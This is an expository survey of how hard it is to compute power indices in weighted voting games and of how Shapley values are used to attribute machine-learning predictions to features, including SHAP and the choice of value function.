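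Computing the Banzhaf value requires counting solutions, not just knowing whether one exists. Such counting problems form the class #P, and a problem in this class is #P-complete if it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Kislaya Prasad and Jerry Kelly showed in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf value of a voter in a weighted voting game is #P-complete. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved the same for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1994.

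The Shapley–Shubik index needs a more careful argument because it weights coalitions of different sizes differently. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, explain how to account for this. A solution that uses k of the m original numbers corresponds to k! × (m − k)! orderings in which the new voter is the pivot. In the example, both solutions use two of the four numbers, so each accounts for 2! × 2! = 4 orderings, and the new voter is the pivot in 8 of the 120. Dividing 8 by 4 gives the number of solutions.

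This division works only if all solutions have the same size, so the proof starts from a problem where they do. Given 3k objects and a list of triples of these objects, the problem is to choose triples so that each object appears in exactly one chosen triple. Every solution therefore uses exactly k triples. A standard method encodes the triples as numbers to be added up.

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra also show that the division is unavoidable, because no translation can always make the number of pivotal orderings equal to the number of solutions. A problem can have seven solutions, but no voter in any game is the pivot in exactly seven orderings. With three or fewer voters, there are at most six orderings. With n voters, where n is at least four, each coalition of s voters that the pivot turns from losing to winning accounts for s! × (n − s − 1)! orderings. This number is always even, so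 the pivot's total is even too.

Large voters can be just as hard to assess as small ones. Matsui and Matsui prove that deciding whether the largest voter has more power than the second largest is also NP-complete for either index. They give two voters weights of T + 1 and T, keep the original numbers as the other weights and set the quota at 3T/2 + 1. With the numbers 6, 5, 4 and 3, this gives [28; 19, 18, 6, 5, 4, 3]. The voter with 19 votes can win with the 6 and the 3, but the voter with 18 votes would be one vote short with the same partners. The two voters differ only when the others in a coalition weigh exactly T/2, so determining whether they have equal power solves the original problem.

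### Counting coalitions by weight

These proofs allow weights with any number of digits. When the weights are small, many coalitions have the same total, and we can count them together without listing each one.

*Generating functions* count coalitions by weight using ordinary algebra. Each voter with weight w gets a bracket (1 + x<sup>w</sup>), where 1 means the voter stays out and x<sup>w</sup> means the voter joins. Multiplying the brackets adds the exponents, so the number in front of x<sup>j</sup> is the number of coalitions with total weight j.

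The committee [51; 50, 49, 1] is the same game as [3; 2, 1, 1], which is easier to work with. To find A's swings, we multiply the brackets for B and C:

(1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + x²

Of the coalitions without A, one has weight 0, two have weight 1 and one has weight 2. A has two votes and the quota is 3, so A has a swing when it joins a coalition of weight 1 or 2, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 swings. For B, the product is (1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + x³. B has a swing only when it joins a coalition of weight 2, which happens once.

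For Luxembourg, the product is (1 + x<sup>4</sup>)<sup>3</sup>(1 + x<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>. It contains only even powers of x, so there is no x<sup>11</sup> term and Luxembourg has no swings. If the quota were eleven, Luxembourg would have a swing whenever the others had exactly ten votes. The coefficient of x<sup>10</sup> is 6, so its Banzhaf value would be 6/32.

The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on how many members a coalition has, so we need a second variable, y, to count them. Each bracket becomes (1 + yx<sup>w</sup>). For A the product is

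(1 + yx)² = 1 + 2yx + y²x²

The term 2yx stands for two coalitions that each have one member and a weight of 1, and y²x² stands for one coalition with two members and a weight of 2. In the Shapley–Shubik index for a three-player game, each one-member coalition counts as 1/6 and the two-member coalition counts as 1/3. A's index is therefore 2 × 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

In *Values of Large Games, VI*, Mann and Shapley (1962) solved the 51-player Electoral College game exactly, using a two-variable formula they had learned from the mathematician David Cantor. They found a systematic bias in favour of the larger states.

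The bias is small when we consider only the blocs, not the citizens who elect them. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (2000) gives the figures for the 1996 election, in which a candidate needed 270 of 538 votes to win.

| Electoral votes | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (California) | 10.0% | 10.8% | 46.6% |
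| 33 | 6.1% | 6.3% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 2.3% |

California had 18 times the votes of the smallest states and about 20 times their power on both indices. The calculation took a few minutes on a 1990s workstation, although the game has more than 51 trillion minimal winning coalitions. A program needs only a table with one entry for each vote total from 0 to 269, and it updates the whole table as it adds each bloc. Finding one bloc's Banzhaf value this way takes fewer than 14,000 additions, so the program does not have to check a thousand trillion coalitions one by one.

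### Faster exact methods

The number of steps in this method grows in proportion to the number of voters, n, times the quota, q, which is written O(nq). Finding the Banzhaf values of all n voters one after another takes O(n²q) steps. The Shapley–Shubik index takes n times longer because the table must also record coalition sizes.

| Method | Banzhaf, all voters | Shapley–Shubik, all voters |
|---|---|---|
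| Repeating the calculation for each voter | O(n²q) | O(n³q) |
| Uno (2003) | O(nq) | O(n²q) |
| Kakimura and Terai (2025) | O(n + q log q) | O(nq log q) |

Uno noticed that calculating each voter's power separately repeats most of the same work. Uno's method builds one set of tables by adding voters from the front of the list and another by adding them from the back. It finds the tenth voter's power by combining the table for the first nine voters with the table for the eleventh onwards. With 50 voters, this is about 16 times faster than starting again for each one.

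Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, go further by multiplying all the brackets together once and then dividing out one voter at a time. For [3; 2, 1, 1], the full product is

(1 + x²)(1 + x)² = 1 + 2x + 2x² + 2x³ + x<sup>4</sup>

Only totals below the quota matter, so we keep the numbers 1, 2 and 2. Their running totals, 1, 3 and 5, are the numbers of coalitions weighing at most 0, 1 and 2. Some of these coalitions include A, so we divide by A's bracket, (1 + x²), to remove them. To do this, we take each running total, subtract the one two places earlier, add the one four places earlier, and so on. This leaves 5 − 1 = 4 coalitions without A that weigh at most 2. One of them has a weight of 0, which is too little for A to bring to the quota, so A has 4 − 1 = 3 swings.

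For B, we divide by (1 + x) and go back one place at a time. There are 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 coalitions without B that weigh at most 2, and 3 − 1 = 2 that weigh at most 1, so B has 3 − 2 = 1 swing.

Dividing out a voter with weight w takes about q/w steps, and voters with equal weights share one calculation. Even if every weight below the quota occurs, the total is at most q × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), or roughly q log q. The initial product can be found just as quickly by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of (1 + x<sup>w</sup>) has only about q/w terms below x<sup>q</sup>, and the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to multiply long polynomials, helps turn the sum back into a product.

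Kakimura and Terai, like Uno, divide the number of swings by 2<sup>n</sup> instead of 2<sup>n−1</sup>. Their Banzhaf index for A would therefore be 3/8, half the usual 3/4. They also date Shapley and Shubik's article to 1964 instead of 1954 in their introduction, but neither slip affects the algorithms.

For a body with 191 members and a quota of 2.5 million votes, roughly the size of the IMF, Uno's method needs about 90 billion steps to compute the Shapley–Shubik index, and Kakimura and Terai's needs about 10 billion. In 2003, Uno thought a personal computer could carry out 100 billion steps in an hour. These estimates ignore constant factors and treat adding two very long numbers as a single step. Kakimura and Terai point out that the counts can have about n binary digits, which could make the real running time up to n times longer.

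### When the weights are huge

All three methods slow down as the quota grows. Multiplying every weight and the quota by ten leaves the game unchanged but makes the table ten times as long, so it helps to find smaller weights that describe the same rule. For the committee, the table has three entries with [3; 2, 1, 1] and 51 with [51; 50, 49, 1]. However, some games cannot be described with small weights.

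Kakimura and Terai's method is faster than earlier ones only if the quota grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of voters. In 2005, Bettina Klinz and Gerhard Woeginger published a method for larger quotas that takes O(n² × 2<sup>n/2</sup>) steps, whatever the weights. It splits the voters into two halves, lists the coalitions within each half and matches them up. This is manageable with 50 voters, when each half has 2<sup>25</sup> coalitions, or about 34 million, but not with 191 voters, when each half has more than 10<sup>28</sup>.

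### Estimating power from the weights

Voters' weights are sometimes a good approximation of their power, as in the Electoral College. In *Approximating Power by Weights*, Kurz (2018) gives precise limits on the error for several indices, but proves that in some cases no such approximation is possible.

Kurz introduces the problem with a company in which three shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small investors own the remaining 14%. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes, any two of the large shareholders can pass it, because together they have at least 51%. One large shareholder and all the small investors together have at most 49%. The three large shareholders therefore have equal power and the small investors have none, even though the third owns about half as much as the first and only slightly more than the small investors combined.

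Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, suggest a looser connection. They conjecture from their calculations that no voter's normalised Banzhaf index is more than twice the largest voter's share of the weight. Petróczy's figures disprove this: a large voter with 20% of the weight, alongside 50 equal small ones, has a normalised index of 47.7%, above the conjectured limit of 40%.

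Another approach, Guillermo Owen's, uses a bell curve to approximate the total weight of many small voters. It becomes inaccurate when a few voters are much larger than the rest, as is common among shareholders. Leech's *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* modifies Owen's method for this case by going through every combination of the few largest voters and using the bell curve only for the others.

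### Estimating power by sampling

Random sampling can estimate the indices for any set of weights. Mann and Shapley used it for the Electoral College in *Values of Large Games, IV* (1960), before they computed the indices exactly. The simplest method shuffles the voters many times and records how often each one is the pivot. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shuffles, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many shuffles.

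Mann and Shapley generated many orderings from each shuffle. To estimate one state's index, they shuffled the other 50 and rotated the resulting order through all 50 starting points. They then inserted the chosen state at each of the 51 possible places in every rotation. Each shuffle therefore produced 50 × 51 = 2,550 orderings, with the chosen state equally often in every position.

Matsui and Matsui's survey describes another improvement, which uses the fact that heavier voters never have less power. Random errors may give a state with 11 votes an estimate of 0.021 and a state with 12 votes an estimate of 0.019. If both estimates come from the same orderings, the best correction is to give both states the average, 0.020. Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui's *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2022) proposes a sampling method that needs fewer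 samples than simple shuffling.

How many samples are enough? Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, answer this with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, three years after Mann and Shapley's first study. To estimate a Banzhaf value, we draw k random coalitions of the other voters and find the proportion at which the voter has a swing. The probability that this proportion is wrong by at least ε is no more than

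2e<sup>−2kε²</sup>

To get an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.01 and require this probability to be at most 0.05. This gives k = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,500 samples. The same number is enough for the Shapley–Shubik index if we sample orderings instead of coalitions.

The formula does not depend on the number of voters, so 18,500 samples are enough for one voter whether the body has 20 members or 20,000. To be 95% sure that all 51 estimates for the Electoral College are within 0.01, we can divide the 5% risk equally among the blocs. This takes about 38,000 samples, which we can reuse for every bloc.

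Sampling needs only a way to check whether a coalition wins, so it also works for rules that no set of weights can describe. Bachrach and colleagues prove that no method limited to checking coalitions can do much better. Their proof covers simple games in general, so it does not rule out better methods that use the weights.

An error of 0.01 is small for California but not for a state with three electoral votes, whose Shapley–Shubik index is 0.0054. An estimate of zero would be within that error for such a state and for an elected member of the UN Security Council, whose index is about 0.0019. If a voter has one swing among 2<sup>50</sup> coalitions, 18,500 samples will almost certainly miss it.

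We might instead ask for an estimate that is always within, say, a factor of two of the true index. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the index is zero, so we could use it to determine whether a voter has any power, which is the NP-complete problem from the start of this section. Kakimura and Terai cite a 2007 result by Edith Elkind and colleagues that approximating the Shapley–Shubik index within any constant factor is intractable unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

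### Comparing a voter's power in two games

A company choosing between two consortia may only need to know which would give it more power, not the exact value of its index in each. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra show that this question is *PP-complete* for both indices. PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of the candidates in a very long list pass some quick test. PP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, which includes all of NP.

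Comparing a player's Banzhaf values in two games is in PP because it amounts to checking whether more than half of a set of coalitions pass a simple test. Suppose we want to know whether A has more power in [51; 50, 49, 1] than in [51; 49, 49, 2]. A can join four coalitions in each game. A coalition from the first game passes if A has a swing there, and one from the second passes if A does not. A has three swings in the first game and two in the second, so 3 + (4 − 2) = 5 of the eight coalitions pass. This is more than half, so A has more power in the first game. If A had the same number of swings in both, exactly half would pass.

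Sampling can quickly distinguish two power index values when the difference is large. But in a game with many voters, the values may differ by a single swing among trillions of coalitions, which a reasonable number of samples would not detect.

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) studies whether voters can gain power by splitting their weight between two identities. In [6; 2, 2, 2], all three voters must agree, and each has an index of 1/3. If one splits into two voters of weight 1, all four must agree, and the two new voters together have 1/2. For the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, deciding whether a voter can gain from a split is at least as hard as any problem in NP. For the unnormalised Banzhaf value, splitting in two never increases a voter's total, because the scores of two voters add up to the score of the voter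 they would form by merging.

### Changing power by adding or removing voters

Someone who can choose which new members to admit may be able to change an existing member's power. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley–Shubik...*, give the example of Poland insisting that Germany's power must not increase if Ukraine joins the European Union. Given a game, a list of possible new voters and a limit on how many can join, their problem is to decide whether some choice of new voters would increase a given voter's index. Other versions of the problem have the aim of decreasing the index, keeping it the same, not increasing it or not decreasing it.

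Kaczmarek and Rothe prove that the problem is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete for all five aims and both indices. NP<sup>PP</sup> is like NP, except that whoever checks a proposed solution can get instant answers to any question in PP. Here a proposed solution is a set of new members, and checking it means comparing the voter's power before and after they join, which is a PP question. Completeness means that the problem is as hard as any other in NP<sup>PP</sup>.

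The proof starts from a logical formula with true-or-false variables. The question is whether we can set the first few variables so that most settings of the rest make the formula true. The choice of new voters represents the settings of the first few variables, and the coalitions in which the existing voter has a swing represent the settings of the rest.

Removing voters is harder to analyse. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, prove NP^PP-completeness only for the Banzhaf value and for three aims: decreasing a voter's power, not increasing it, and keeping it the same. They illustrate the problem with the game [8; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1]. A voter with a weight of 2 has a swing when the other members of a coalition have six or seven votes in total. This happens in 8 of the 32 possible coalitions of other voters, so the voter's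 Banzhaf value is 1/4. If a voter with a weight of 3 leaves and the quota stays at 8, the value falls to 3/16. If another voter with a weight of 2 leaves instead, it remains 1/4.

Kaczmarek and Rothe argue that this hardness protects voting bodies against manipulation. NP-hardness alone offers little protection because modern software can often solve large NP-complete problems, but problems in NP<sup>PP</sup> are far beyond such software. This argument is weaker for bodies with ordinary weights. The proof for adding voters uses a separate block of digits for each condition in the formula, so even ten variables and twenty conditions produce weights with more than fifty digits. With small weights, each comparison is quick and the main difficulty is the number of possible choices. If the European Union were choosing among the six Western Balkan states, there would be only 63 possible enlargements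 to check.

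## Features take the place of voters, 2001 to 2017

Shapley's formula needs only a set of players, which need not be people, and a number for each coalition. A predictive model can provide both. The model takes *features*, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the risk of a heart attack. If the features are the players, their Shapley values divide the credit for the prediction among them. Choosing the value function, which assigns each coalition its number, is difficult. Researchers tried several between 2001 and 2017 and still disagree about which is best.

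### Sharing out the fit of a regression

A linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features, which statisticians call predictors. Its R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. When predictors are correlated, it is hard to divide R² among them, and the usual calculation can give a useful predictor a negative share. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001) addressed this by treating the predictors as players. The value of a coalition is the R² of a regression that uses only its members.

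According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland had already divided R² in this way in 1991, without realising that they were using the Shapley value. Stufken pointed out the connection a year later, but Lipovetsky and Conklin did not know of either paper.

Pintér gives an example with three predictors.

| Predictors used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
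| R² | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |

Predictor 1 explains no variance alone, so a method that scored each predictor separately would give it zero. It also adds nothing to predictor 3, but it raises R² from 1/4 to 1/3 when added to predictor 2, and from 3/8 to 2/5 when added to both. Its Shapley value is 1/6 × 1/12 + 1/3 × 1/40, or about 0.022. The other two predictors get about 0.168 and 0.210, and the three values add up to the full R² of 0.4.

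Pintér also proves that Young's conditions single out the Shapley value among regression games, although they fail to do so among voting games.

### Choosing features for a classifier

A classifier assigns each case to a class, such as spam or not spam for an email. Extra features can make it less accurate on new cases, so its designers often want to keep only the useful ones. Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, made the features the players and defined v(S) as the accuracy of a classifier trained using only the features in S and tested on examples not used in training. With no features, a classifier does best by always choosing the most common class, so v(no features) is that class's share of the examples. A journal article, *Feature Selection via Coalitional Game Theory*, followed in 2007.

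The committee [51; 50, 49, 1] illustrates this. Let A, B and C be features that are either 1 or 0, and suppose a case belongs to class 1 only when A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. If all eight combinations are equally common, five belong to class 0, so v(no features) = 5/8. A classifier that uses only A can reach an accuracy of 7/8. Adding just one of B and C does not improve accuracy, but adding both raises it to 1. Without A, accuracy stays at 5/8. The Shapley values are 7/24 for A and 1/24 each for B and C.

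Training a new classifier for every coalition is impossible with thousands of features, so Cohen and colleagues sampled small coalitions, using orderings of at most 20 features. They tested the method on seven datasets with 278 to 20,000 features. Their best version started with all the features and repeatedly removed those with the lowest scores. On a dataset about irregular heartbeats, it kept 21 of 278 features and classified 84% of the test cases correctly, more than any other method they tried.

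### Explaining one prediction

Accuracy scores measure how well a model performs on a whole dataset, but someone denied a loan by a bank's model wants to know why it turned them down. The model is already trained and needs a value for every feature, so we have to decide what it outputs when a feature is absent.

In a voting game, a voter outside the coalition votes no, and the rule gives the result. Leaving a feature out of a model is less straightforward, because a missing age, for example, is not an age of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a model is not a cooperative game until someone has defined what it means for a feature to be absent.

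Let the classifier be the committee's rule, f = A and (B or C), and let the input be (1, 1, 1), for which the output is 1. The simplest option is to set every absent feature to 0. The output is then 1 exactly when the features present include A and at least one of B and C. This is the same game as the committee's vote, with 0 as a no vote, so the Shapley values of A, B and C are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

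In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) kept the known features fixed and averaged the model's output over all possible values of the others, giving every combination equal weight.

| Features known to be 1 | Output with absent features set to 0 | Output averaged over absent features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3/8 |
| A | 0 | 3/4 |
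| B | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

With averaging, A adds 3/8 to the empty coalition and 1/2 to each of the others, so its Shapley value is

1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/24

B adds 1/8 when no other feature is known, 1/4 when only A is known, and nothing once C is known. Its score is 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12, and C's is the same. The three scores add up to 5/8 instead of 1 because the average output is 3/8 before we know any features.

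Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain why removing one feature at a time, as earlier general methods did, is not enough. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result certain, so both values appear irrelevant under such a method. But if both are hidden, the chance of a 1 falls to 3/4. The Shapley value divides the missing 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each. The same problem arises for B and C in the committee, since either can replace the other. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, call the score from removing a single feature the *counterfactual* value, which is zero for both B and C.

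Feature scores can also be negative, whereas voting power cannot, because an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. If the input is (0, 1, 1), the output is 0, and averaging gives A a score of −11/24 and B and C 1/24 each. A's value lowers the prediction from the average of 3/8, while B's and C's values raise it slightly. If we set absent features to 0 instead, all three scores are zero, because A already has the value that stands for absence. These zero scores explain the output poorly, since changing A would change it.

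### Counting changes across a dataset

*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) avoided the problem of absent features. Its players are features, each with two or more possible states. A complete set of states is called a profile, and its value is the class, 0 or 1, that a classifier gives it. A feature's score describes its influence across the whole dataset.

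They found that symmetry, the null-player condition and additivity together force every score to be zero. Symmetry here also requires that relabelling a feature's states, such as swapping its 0s and 1s, leaves every score unchanged. For example, suppose one classifier outputs 1 only for (1, 1, 1) and another only for (0, 1, 1). Swapping A's labels turns one into the other, so A must have the same score in both. Their sum outputs 1 whenever B and C are both 1, whatever A is, so A is a null player there. By additivity, A's two equal scores add up to zero, so each is zero. Every classifier is a sum of such single-profile classifiers, so A always scores zero. This argument does not apply to Shapley's theorem, in which being present and being absent are not interchangeable.

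Datta and colleagues therefore replaced additivity with a weaker condition. If we keep the profiles in one class fixed and split those in the other into two groups, a feature's score on the full dataset must equal the sum of its scores on the fixed class combined with each group. Apart from a constant factor, the only measure that satisfies all the conditions is the number of times that changing the feature's state changes the class. When every feature has two states, Datta and colleagues identify this measure with Banzhaf's raw count of swings. For the committee, their formula gives 6, 2 and 2 instead of 3, 1 and 1, because it counts each swing twice, once from each state of the feature.

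In a test on Google's display advertising, Datta and colleagues found the strongest influence in a Spanish-language advertisement, which was clearly aimed at Spanish speakers. But the measure counts pairs of profiles that differ in just one feature. A real dataset with many features may contain few or no such pairs, and the count is then close to zero however much the feature matters. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, where they proposed measures based on deliberately changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs. Part of their method estimates Shapley values.

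### SHAP

The version that became popular is SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction in the same form, as a starting value plus one number for each feature. Three of the six already used Shapley values. For the committee with averaging, the explanation is

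1 = 3/8 + 11/24 + 1/12 + 1/12

Lundberg and Lee required feature scores to have three properties. *Local accuracy* means the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction. *Missingness* means a feature missing from the input scores zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall. They used Young's 1985 theorem, whose strong monotonicity condition corresponds to consistency, to prove that only the Shapley value has all three properties.

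The theorem applies only once a value function has been chosen, so it gives no basis for choosing one. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S. In a loan model, if S contains only an income of £30,000, v(S) is the average output for people with that income. Because such averages are hard to estimate, they suggested assuming that the features are independent and averaging over everyone instead. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had presented the idea as an extension of Štrumbelj's method, which also ignores any dependence between features. Most SHAP calculations therefore used a different value function from the one in SHAP's definition.

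### Four ways to remove a feature

*Retraining* defines v(S) as the output of a new model trained only on the features in S. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this method in 2009 before switching to averaging. Retraining never feeds a model invented values, but it requires a separate model for each coalition. Chen and colleagues also object that the new models may have little to do with the one we want to explain.

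A *baseline* replaces each absent feature with a fixed value:

v(S) = f(features in S from the input, all others from the baseline)

Using a baseline makes the scores easy to compute, but they depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, being male scores 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. An average baseline removes this difference but represents a person who is half male and half female.

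Even without such coding problems, the choice of baseline determines which comparison the scores explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product of two features, and the same happens in the committee. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), A never changes, so it scores zero and B and C get 1/2 each. These scores explain the difference between the outputs at (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

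*Marginal* averaging replaces the absent features with values from cases in a dataset, whether or not those cases resemble the input:

v(S) = average output over all cases, with the features in S set to their values in the input

*Conditional* averaging uses only the cases that match the input on the features in S:

v(S) = average output over the cases that share the input's values for S

If the features are independent, the two give the same result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's uniform averaging is the special case in which every combination of values is equally likely.

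Dependence between features can greatly change the scores. Suppose that in the data C always equals A, while B is independent, and each feature is 1 half of the time. The average output is 1/2. With conditional averaging, A must be 1 whenever C is 1, so knowing only that C is 1 raises the expected output to 1, as knowing only that A is 1 does. With marginal averaging, knowing that C is 1 does not change the values used for A, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Knowing only that A is 1 raises it just to 3/4, because the replacement values for B and C may both be 0.

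| Value function for f = A and (B or C) at (1, 1, 1) | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Uniform averaging | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| Marginal averaging, when C always equals A | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
| Conditional averaging, when C always equals A | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Retraining would also produce the last row if each new model were as accurate as possible, because a model trained without A could use C instead.

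Marginal averaging describes the formula more closely, but it relies on the model's output for combinations that never occur, such as A = 1 with C = 0, where a complicated model may behave strangely. Conditional averaging avoids these combinations but mixes facts about the model with facts about the data. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal averaging for learning how a model works, and conditional averaging for learning what information its predictions depend on. Conditional averaging may reveal, for example, that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it.

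Conditional averages are also much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. We can accept people of similar height, but then we have to decide how similar they must be, and with many features there may still be too few matches.

### What people use now

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, report that the two best-known SHAP programs, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, typically use marginal averaging. Sarpong and Commey add that TreeSHAP also offers a form of conditional averaging, based on how the training data passed through the model's decision trees. Marginal and conditional averaging give different scores when features are correlated, so a published SHAP score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

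Papers also use "interventional" in two senses. Marzouk and colleagues use it for marginal averaging, because that method sets the numbers that go into the model without changing anything in the world. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a different approach, based on cause and effect among the features. If education affects income, setting someone's education changes their expected income, but setting their income does not change their expected education. Under conditional averaging, knowing either one would change the expected value of the other.

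*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses a causal value function of this kind. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each causal link instead of each feature. Such methods require a diagram of which features cause which, and Chen and colleagues note that most applications lack one.

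### The axioms applied to models

Shapley's four axioms are still a common reason for using Shapley values to explain models. *TopoSHAP* (2026), for example, cites them. All four hold for any of these value functions, but they are statements about the cooperative game, so their implications for the model depend on how we turned it into a game.

*Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus v(no features). This requirement is easier to defend for features than for voters, where Felsenthal and Machover objected that there is often nothing to divide. If a model puts a patient's risk 20 percentage points above average, it is reasonable to ask where those points come from. But the total depends on the value function, as the table shows, and efficiency matters much less to someone who only wants to rank the features. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value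 and Banzhaf Index* (2025) therefore allows the scores to add up to a different total.

*Symmetry* requires equal scores for two features that make the same contributions to v. With conditional averaging, the scores can differ from what the features' roles in the formula would suggest. When C always equals A, A and C get equal scores, although A is essential in the formula and C is not. B and C have the same role in the formula but get different scores.

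Some researchers give up symmetry when they know that one feature causes another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* counts only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. If A causes C, A gets the whole 1/2 and C gets nothing, which seems right if C merely copies A. Sun and colleagues object that this rule never credits a cause for what it adds once its effect is already present, even if the cause also influences the output directly.

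With a baseline or marginal averaging, the *null-player* condition guarantees that a feature the model ignores will score zero. With conditional averaging, an ignored feature can score highly if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional averaging still gives body mass index a high score because it is correlated with features such as blood pressure. This doesn't violate the axiom, because body mass index is not a null player in the conditional game. A programmer looking for a bug would find such a score misleading, but someone checking for hidden discrimination might want it.

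*Additivity* is more natural for models than for voting rules, because many models are sums or averages of smaller ones, such as hundreds of decision trees. If we fill in absent features with the same data for every tree, a feature's score in the averaged model is the average of its scores in the trees. This no longer holds if each tree votes for a class and the model outputs only the majority class.

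Additivity can be used to score even a single yes-or-no classifier by splitting it into simpler ones. This doesn't work for voting rules, because a classifier may output 1 for one exact set of features and 0 for every other set, including larger ones, while a voting rule may not. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the committee is the sum of three such classifiers, one each for AB, AC and ABC. In the one for ABC, symmetry and efficiency give every feature 1/3. C is a null player in the sum of the classifiers for AB and ABC, so its total there is 0 and it must score −1/3 in the one for AB. The scores in that classifier must sum to zero, so A and B get 1/6 each. Similarly, the classifier for AC gives B −1/3 and A and C 1/6 each. The totals are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. This derivation uses neither Dubey's transfer axiom nor any game with values other than 0 and 1.

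## Computing feature scores, 2017 to 2026

A model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions, and each coalition's value may be an average over many predictions. SHAP became popular before anyone knew how hard its exact scores are to compute. When features are independent, the difficulty depends on how hard it is to compute a much simpler quantity, the model's average output.

### Scores and average outputs

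If features are independent, marginal and conditional averaging give the same value function. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing a model's SHAP scores is then as hard as computing its expected output, up to a modest amount of extra work. One direction of this equivalence follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the expected output. Subtracting their sum from the prediction therefore gives the expected output.

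The other direction shows how to find the scores if we can compute expected outputs for any feature probabilities we choose. Take the classifier f = A and (B or C) at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is 1 half of the time. A contributes 3/8 to the empty coalition and 1/2 to each of the others, so the totals for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are 3/8, 1 and 1/2. A's Shapley value depends only on these three totals. We can make them the coefficients of a polynomial:

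3/8 + z + z²/2

We can evaluate this polynomial without knowing its coefficients. For any number z, we replace the probability p that B is 1 with (p + z)/(1 + z), and do the same for C. The new probability is a weighted average of two cases, one where the feature is known to be 1 (weight z) and one where it is unknown (weight 1). A coalition of k known features therefore gets the weight z<sup>k</sup>, and the polynomial equals (1 + z)² times the amount that fixing A at 1 adds to the expected output under the new probabilities.

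If z = 1, B and C are each 1 with probability 3/4. The expected output is 15/16 with A fixed at 1, and 15/32 if A keeps its usual probability of 1/2. The difference is 15/32, and multiplying by 4 gives 15/8, which matches 3/8 + 1 + 1/2. Repeating this for two other values of z gives three equations for the three totals. With n features, the method needs n values of z, far fewer than the 2<sup>n</sup> coalitions.

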